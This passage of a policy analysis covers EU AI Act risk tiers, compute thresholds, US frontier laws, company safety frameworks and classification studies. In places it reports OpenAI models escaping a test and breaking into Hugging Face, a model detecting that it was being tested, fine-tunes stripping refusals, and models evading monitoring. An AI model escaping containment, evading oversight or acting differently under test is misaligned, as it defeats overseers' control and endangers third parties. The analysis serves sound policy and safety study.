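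The Council wanted to apply the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. Providers could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, but only if they did so in good faith and had no reason to believe that people would misuse the system.

The condition about misuse is hard to apply to a popular chatbot. A provider with millions of business customers has good reason to believe that some of them will use it to sort job applications. A strict reading would therefore limit the exclusion mainly to providers of obscure products, while a lenient one would let a provider avoid the duties by adding one sentence to its instructions. The 2024 Act did not adopt the clause for general-purpose systems, although the exemption in Article 25 for providers that forbid high-risk use relies on a similar idea.

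The Parliament proposed duties for foundation models, including steps to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, regardless of the purpose of the systems built on them. The final law covers models in a separate chapter and applies the rules on intended purpose to the systems. Those rules do not specify which tier applies to a chatbot sold for any purpose.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk, if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies in particular when the system can do such tasks and the provider can reasonably foresee that people will use it for them.

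To exclude those uses, the provider has to state the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials, including contracts, usage policies, advertisements and technical documents. An exclusion that appears only in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses.

The Commission looks at the provider's whole presentation of a system, which is similar to FDA's approach to "objective intent". Under that approach, a general claim on the label does not protect a firm whose other conduct points to a specific use. However, the Commission does not classify systems by what they could do. In its chapter on Annex III, it notes that software for evaluating business tenders is not a hiring tool merely because it could judge a sole trader's offer.

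A provider might challenge paragraph 12 on the grounds that the Act separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, while the Commission uses foreseeability to decide the intended purpose. The Court of Justice's ruling on the BioSemi brain recorder would help the provider, because the court relied on the purpose the maker intended. But the Act's definition of intended purpose takes advertising into account, and a company that advertises an assistant for any task has arguably specified every task. The Commission's case is weaker against a provider that makes modest claims but doesn't list the uses it excludes.

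Suppose a company sells a general assistant for "any task at work". Its website shows a manager using the assistant to compare job applicants, but its terms of service prohibit use in hiring. Under paragraph 12 the assistant is high-risk, because the advertising contradicts the terms. The company therefore has the provider's duties for a high-risk system, even though customers mostly use the assistant to write emails.

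Another company sells a chatbot for drafting and translation. In its instructions, advertisements, contracts and technical documents, the company excludes ranking applicants, scoring credit and the other listed uses, and none of its examples suggests them. The chatbot is probably not high-risk. If a recruiter uses it to rank applicants anyway, the recruiter has probably changed the chatbot's intended purpose and become its provider under Article 25.

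The third company, a software firm, builds a shortlisting tool for recruiters on top of the drafting chatbot. The tool's stated purpose makes it high-risk, even if a recruiter approves each shortlist, and the firm is its provider. If the firm instead builds a tool that only files CVs in a searchable database, it can use an exception to the high-risk classification.

| Product or use | Tier | Who has the provider's duties |
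|---|---|---|
| General assistant, exclusion only in the terms of service | High-risk | Maker of the assistant |
| Drafting chatbot with consistent limits | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| Recruiter ranks applicants with the drafting chatbot | Probably high-risk | Probably the recruiter |
| Shortlisting tool built on the drafting chatbot | High-risk | Software firm |
| CV database built on the drafting chatbot | Exempt | Software firm only documents and registers the exception |

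An applicant ranked unfairly suffers the same harm whether the software is a general assistant, a drafting chatbot or a shortlisting tool, but the party responsible for preventing that harm changes. A large AI company can test for bias far more easily than a recruiter with five staff, and if the duty moves to the recruiter, the recruiter may not know it exists.

Paragraph 12 also concerns what the provider states, so the maker of the general assistant could leave the high-risk tier by rewriting its materials, without making the assistant refuse to rank applicants. The change would help if fewer customers then used the assistant for hiring, but the assistant could still rank applicants.

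In the 2026 amendment, lawmakers used a stricter criterion to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has also covered systems whose makers never intended such images, if the systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers of these systems therefore need technical measures as well as careful wording. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for chatbots that rank job applicants, though improper rankings are harder to detect than prohibited images.

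### Whether the guidelines are final

The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. Article 6 required the European Commission to issue them by 2 February, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a page from a seller of compliance software, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

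Paragraph 12 could therefore still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Freshfields expects them to shape market practice and supervisors' demands. The firm describes paragraph 12 slightly more cautiously than the Commission does, writing that a broadly presented system "may potentially" have a high-risk purpose.

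Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office will supervise a system such as a chatbot when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. National authorities will normally supervise a shortlisting tool that a separate firm has built on someone else's model. The AI Office and national authorities could disagree about when a recruiter's use of a chatbot gives it a new intended purpose.

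### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay, late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025). More than 110 EU-based businesses had also supported a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), from IAPP,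 the privacy profession's association.

The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are more predictable for companies, but the duties may still take effect before all the standards are ready, which was the original problem.

The delay applies to the sorting rules as well as the safety duties. Until December 2027, providers do not have to classify hiring or credit systems under Article 6, register an exception or take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The high-risk rules have no compliance record yet, so no one can know how many providers will classify their systems correctly or how often authorities will overrule them.

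A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027, for example, and sell it unchanged for years. AI companies tend to update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

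### Too wide or too easy to leave

Some critics think the high-risk tier is too broad. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects to overregulation and to excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. The Commission's examples lend some support to the view that the tier is too broad. Under the draft, a website that ranks self-employed people for customers seeking help with various tasks is high-risk, because the ranking affects the workers' income. That effect is real, but the Act then puts the website in the same tier as software that helps police assess suspects.

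Kretschmer and colleagues criticise the method more than the size of the tier. They think the EU created needless complexity by starting from possible harms and working back to measures that might prevent them, which suits products with few uses better than it suits AI. They would rely more on liability, divided between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. Liability avoids the need to predict every use, but it depends on someone noticing the harm, and an applicant unfairly rejected by software may never learn that software was involved.

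Paragraph 12 could make the tier much wider by bringing in general chatbots that most people use for harmless tasks. Whether that is over-classification depends on whether one counts the share of high-risk uses or their number. If people have 100 million conversations a week with a chatbot, and one in 10,000 ranks job applicants, then ranking is 0.01% of its use. That share seems a poor reason to regulate the whole product, but it amounts to 10,000 rankings a week.

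Critics on the other side think the tier is too easy to leave. In September 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other campaign groups asked them to remove the exceptions that providers apply to themselves. The groups called the provision a dangerous loophole because it lets a company decide whether the duties apply to it. The Commission's narrow reading and the bar on profiling address part of this objection, but the provider's judgement still stands unless an authority looks into it.

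Registration at least shows authorities which systems to look into. An employer can also check the database before buying a tool, as the Commission encourages deployers to do. Once the rules apply, the number of registered exceptions will give the first evidence of how many providers claim one.

The duty to document and register applies to a provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list but claims an exception. It does not apply to a provider that describes its product so that the intended purpose includes no listed use. The drafting chatbot in the example would therefore not appear in the database, even if recruiters across Europe used it to rank applicants.

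## Tiers for AI models by training compute and tested capability

The AI Act's high-risk tier depends on the purpose a provider states, but a separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It puts duties on the company that trains a model, and the heaviest duties depend mainly on how much compute the training used. California and New York also use compute, with a higher threshold. The leading AI companies have their own tiers, based on what a model can do in tests.

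### Three compute thresholds

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 25 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) allow estimates based on a model's architecture, as here, or on the hardware used to train it.

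| Operations | Law | Effect of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU | The Commission counts the model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video |
| 10^25 | EU | The Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | California, New York | The model is a "frontier model" |

The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's interpretation of the Act, while the other two are written into the laws. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example if a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or escapes human control. The model with 200 billion parameters used three times the training compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but less than a third of the American threshold.

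Under the Act, the total includes the main training run, fine-tuning before release, and the compute used to generate artificial training data. California adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results.

### Contesting the presumption and going below the threshold

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk tier. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it is below that threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

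A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that providers can know their compute in advance because training takes considerable planning. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the tier.

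Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 operations on a model that translates between 200 languages but scores poorly on tests of programming and science. The company could use those results to contest the presumption. The Commission might still point to the number of people who rely on the translations, because the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* cover a model's reach as well as its parameters, data and compute. The Act presumes a high impact once a provider offers the model to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach measures exposure, which compute and capability tests cannot measure.

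The provider bears the burden of proof for models above the threshold, and the Commission bears it for models below. REACH similarly places the burden on companies under authorisation and on authorities under restriction. Few authorities have the staff to examine everything below a threshold closely, so where the threshold is set matters a great deal.

The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, and gives better algorithms as a reason to adjust them. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act that took effect in July 2026.

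### What model providers owe to developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and give information to developers who build products on the model. Annex XII of the Act lists what developers must be told, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the technical means of connecting the model to other software, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the data used in training. This information should explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for developers to meet their own duties. Providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from these documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

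Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission told Xinhua that the risks include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights (*EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

The information that model providers give developers is more like a safety data sheet than an exposure scenario. It describes the model and leaves the uses to the developer, so a firm that builds a shortlisting tool learns the model's input limits and intended tasks but may get no evidence on whether the model treats women and men alike when it ranks applicants. Developers avoid the sets of fifty copied scenarios that REACH inspectors found, but the firm that knows the least about the model has to do the testing.

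### The one-third rule

Most companies fine-tune an existing large model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, rather than train one from scratch. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model when its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

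A European Commission spokesperson said that firms making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with the full obligations, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* The Commission's *General FAQ* expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. When they do, their duties cover only the modification.

Suppose a firm uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model that was trained with 3 × 10^25. The fine-tune uses 0.33% of the original compute and would need 100 times more to reach the one-third threshold. Yet 10^23 operations is the Commission's threshold for an entire general-purpose model. Changing a model's behaviour can take far less compute, since a few thousand examples can teach it to answer requests that its maker trained it to refuse.

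The same fine-tune has a different legal effect on a smaller model:

| Compute of the original model | One-third line | Share taken by a 10^23 fine-tune | Does the firm become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 50% | Yes |
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10% | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 0.33% | No |

The firm that modifies the weakest model takes on a provider's duties, while the firm that modifies the strongest does not. A firm's share of compute is a reasonable guide to how much of the model's ability it added, but a poor guide to how dangerous the result is, because a small fine-tune of a strong model keeps the abilities the model already had.

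The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and treat the one-third rule only as a presumption, while the FAQ reads more like a fixed rule. A firm that uses the modified model for hiring may still have duties under the high-risk rules and Article 25, but those duties concern the system and its purpose. They would not require anyone to check whether the fine-tune had removed the model's refusals to help with cyberattacks. If the original provider lets people download the model, it may never learn of the change.

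### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

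On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler described supervision before August as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have their paperwork ready. REACH inspectors also began by asking about documents.

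The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for developers who think a model provider's documentation is inadequate. The developers' channel could fill a gap like the one REACH inspectors found, where customers seldom told suppliers about uses the data sheet did not cover. But it depends on developers being willing to report a company they rely on.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported criticism from Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers took effect shortly after the break-in, so the incident is better evidence of the need for prompt incident reports than of how well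 the AI Office performs.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. Both put the heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither state requires its approval before a model is released.

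AI companies had frameworks before the states required them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Training compute determines which developers need a framework, much as tonnage under REACH determines how much a company must find out about a chemical. Each developer then defines its own capability levels. In California, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

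Members of Congress have proposed going further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is close to what FDA requires for class III devices. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

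### Levels that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed.

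GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI first judged that the model might reach this level, and after more evaluations announced on 1 September 2026 that it had (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The level means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation led to stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved copies and closer monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

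OpenAI released the model to the public two days after the announcement, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed. So the top tier added safeguards without keeping the product off the market. That may be the right result, because a capable model with good safeguards can be safer than a weaker one without them. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations, and judged that its own safeguards were enough, whereas a device maker seeking approval for a class III product has to persuade the FDA.

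The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards if the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the next capability threshold. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to check that these were enough. A model with unclear test results therefore moved up a tier, the opposite of the default for most uses under REACH.

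The first version of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause development if it could not implement the next level's safeguards in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version, citing benefits and shortcomings from two years of use. The new version dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. A company under commercial pressure can rewrite a voluntary tier much faster than the EU can amend REACH, whether the change strengthens or weakens it.

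### Testing the Astra models

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published evidence on OpenAI's rating. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

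The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured hazard rather than exposure, which depends on who can use the model and how well the public version's safeguards work. The network also had no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result does not show that the models could break into a defended company as easily. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the jump between the two generations is hard to dismiss.

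This kind of test can be used to sort models into tiers, because it separates two models from the same company by the ability that matters. Its weakness is that once a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, the next model can do no better on it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The institute's previous range, a small and weakly defended network, had been beaten only in April.

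### Taking cyberattack material out of training

A developer can also try to lower the hazard itself. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The change cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The rest of the gain probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which the company did not want to remove.

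Moonshot made the model's weights (its parameters) public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Once people can download a model, its developer cannot monitor them or block their requests, so limiting its abilities is one of the few safeguards that still apply. A buyer could reverse even that by fine-tuning the model on the missing material with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and would probably not become a provider under the one-third rule. Leaving out some of the text changes training compute very little, so a compute threshold puts both versions in the same tier.

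### How well compute tracks capability

Compute was once a fair stand-in for capability, because companies made better models largely by training bigger ones. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from other sources. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024 and roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* separates gains due to compute from gains due to better software, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

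Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10^26 operations in a training run, and often much less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thought a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that figure in a single run.

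Meanwhile, capability kept rising. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a software task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the later figure based on a newer and harder set of tasks.

McCandlish's figure covers one training run, whereas California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Some of these models may exceed 10^26 operations on the legal count. A model that does not is outside California's definition of a frontier model, so its developer need not publish the safety report that state law requires before a frontier model's release. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for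 large developers, the same as the EU's.

A lower threshold would bring in more of the strong models but also more weak ones. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. It would be in the tier even though it is far weaker than most models of 2026, while a more efficient model with better scores could be left out. But a company knows how much compute it will use before training, when a regulator could still ask for safeguards during development. No one can test a model before it exists, so compute makes more sense for deciding which developers to watch than for deciding how dangerous a model is.

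### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing shared limits on a different measure, perplexity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reported the proposal as a way to coordinate a slowdown. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a better model has a lower score. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

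Pachocki argued that pretraining loss captures broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, around seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

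On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They backed perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that their post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

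Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses in reply and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show this, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
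|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If regulators had banned any model with a loss below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads OpenAI's data as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining.

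Kaplan next objects that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse. Changing how training ends, or adding a second training goal, can raise loss without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this costs a developer almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could catch the lie.

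He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model to 2.67 for its largest. This evidence is thin because it comes from only four models, which the company audited itself. Kaplan called it preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at detecting that it was being tested.

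OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted this but expected the monitoring models to improve as well. He has the better evidence on what a limit should measure, because the table shows that loss ranks models in the wrong order. Loss is easier to defend as an early warning than as the basis for a limit, and Kaplan also supports that use.

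Companies would also struggle to apply a common limit to each other's models. A model's loss depends on how the company splits text into tokens and on the text it tests with, as Mowshowitz notes. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761 on OpenAI's test and Claude Fable 5.2's is 0.237 on Anthropic's, so these figures can't be used to tell which model predicts text better. An outside body could run both models on the same secret text, but it would need access to the base models, which companies rarely share.

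Kaplan proposed tracking loss together with capability after all training, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies to test models before release, and he wants a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The waiting period resembles the FDA's review before sale, except that it would apply to the developer's own use of the model, which can begin months before any customer has access.

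## Experiments on classifying AI systems and on chatbots used for medical advice

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can count how many providers choose the wrong tier. Researchers have instead asked people and language models to classify AI systems and examined their mistakes. Others have asked general chatbots for medical advice to test an assumption behind the tiers, that a product does roughly what its maker says it is for.

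### Sixteen people and eight systems

The most direct test of whether people put the same system in the same tier is in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 16 people who worked on AI, seven of them with a legal background, to place AI systems in the four tiers of a draft of the Act. Each person classified four systems using only the relevant legal provisions, and four others using a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a tier. The researchers rotated the systems so that each of the eight was classified both ways.

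The researchers measured accuracy only on the four systems that should have been easy because the draft itself discussed such cases, for example a spam filter and a chatbot. People chose the right tier in 21 of 32 answers (65.6%) without the tree and 23 of 32 (71.9%) with it, a difference too small to show that the tree helps. The error rate is more informative, since people who worked on AI and had just reread the rules got about a third of the easy cases wrong. Without the tree, those with a legal background did somewhat better than the others, with 10 right answers out of 14 against 11 out of 18.

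The other four systems came from studies that had described them as hard to classify. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. A score below 0.67 is too low for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the hard systems was 0.23 without the tree and 0.09 with it. On the easy ones it was 0.32 without the tree and 0.44 with it. The table shows where people using the tree still disagreed.

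| System | Tiers people argued for | Point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises patients' emotions | Limited, high | Could a system meant to help patients breach their rights? |
| Detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep them driving | High, unacceptable | Does it distort the driver's behaviour or help the driver? |
| Social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to assist treatment | Limited, unacceptable | Does it harm a vulnerable group? |
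| Transcribes speech | Minimal, limited | Does it interact with people, who must then be told? |
| Estimates whether an offender will reoffend | High, unacceptable | Are offenders a vulnerable group? |

Nearly half of the people who classified the emotion recogniser with the decision tree chose the limited tier, although it was one of the easy cases. Participants sometimes disagreed about how much harm a system would do, even after reading the same description of its purpose. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

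Some of the disagreement may come from the tree, whose first question is whether a system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. The Act mostly avoids that question by listing practices and uses. The Commission's later examples, which pair similar systems that fall on opposite sides of the line, would probably have helped too, since participants asked for more concrete definitions and examples.

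### Practitioners and their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people more like those who will classify systems in practice. Their 78 participants worked for an industrial company with more than 100,000 employees, and each used a web questionnaire based on the final Act to classify a system of their own. The researchers watched 11 of them and logged the clicks of the other 67. Because everyone classified a different system, the study could not measure agreement. It also gives no error rate, but it does show where people went wrong.

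Several participants answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, even though the tier depends on its intended purpose. This mistake can lead people to classify an ordinary product as prohibited. The researchers blame the wording of the ban, which describes actions and outcomes more than kinds of system.

Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act defined differently from the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could apply the wrong one without noticing. The 2026 amendment should reduce that confusion, but for other products it left a harder question in place: whether another EU law requires an outside body to assess them. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with at least one question, and nine named the one about outside assessment.

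People with a clearly defined product classified it more confidently than people whose product had many functions or was still in development. Unsure participants sometimes carried on with an answer that might be wrong. Five of the ten observed participants who replied to a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

Participants turned most often to definitions and worked examples, and found links to the Act's text the least useful. This suggests that the list of practical examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* may help. Only six of the 67 participants opened an expert's contact details, although the group rated having an expert available as the most helpful kind of support.

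Expertise in a single field may not be enough. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, published in 2023, the computer scientists on a mixed team recognised some high-risk cases that their colleagues missed. A small firm may have neither a computer scientist nor a lawyer to spare for classifying AI systems. Unlike the participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study, it is also unlikely to have a questionnaire that legal experts have checked. Those three researchers, all affiliated with Siemens, recruited most participants through the company's internal channels, which probably attracted people with some interest in the subject.

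### How many systems nobody could place

In March 2023, when the Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), a survey of AI systems that companies use in functions such as recruitment. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk and left 40% unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The survey covered 106 systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which later grew to 641. Most of the database comes from industry, and the 2023 work predates the exceptions that providers can now apply to themselves.

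The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) used the final Act and a larger sample of 628 German AI startups. A language model classified 2,451 uses from descriptions on the companies' websites, and people with legal expertise reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups, or 11%.

The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law became clearer. The later study gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use, so a firm with one plainly high-risk product could count as classified even if the tiers of its other products were unclear. A startup's website also describes its product more simply than its engineers would.

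Of the 559 startups that the reviewers could classify, 142 (25%) had a high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's 2021 forecast, which put 5% to 15% of AI applications in the high-risk tier, does not apply to German startups. But the 25% is a share of companies, not applications, and the companies had about four uses each. If each of the 142 startups had one high-risk use, those uses would be about 6% of the total, which is within the forecast. The reviewers also ignored the exceptions to the high-risk tier, so their count is probably too high. The institute, which supports startups, recommended delaying the high-risk rules.

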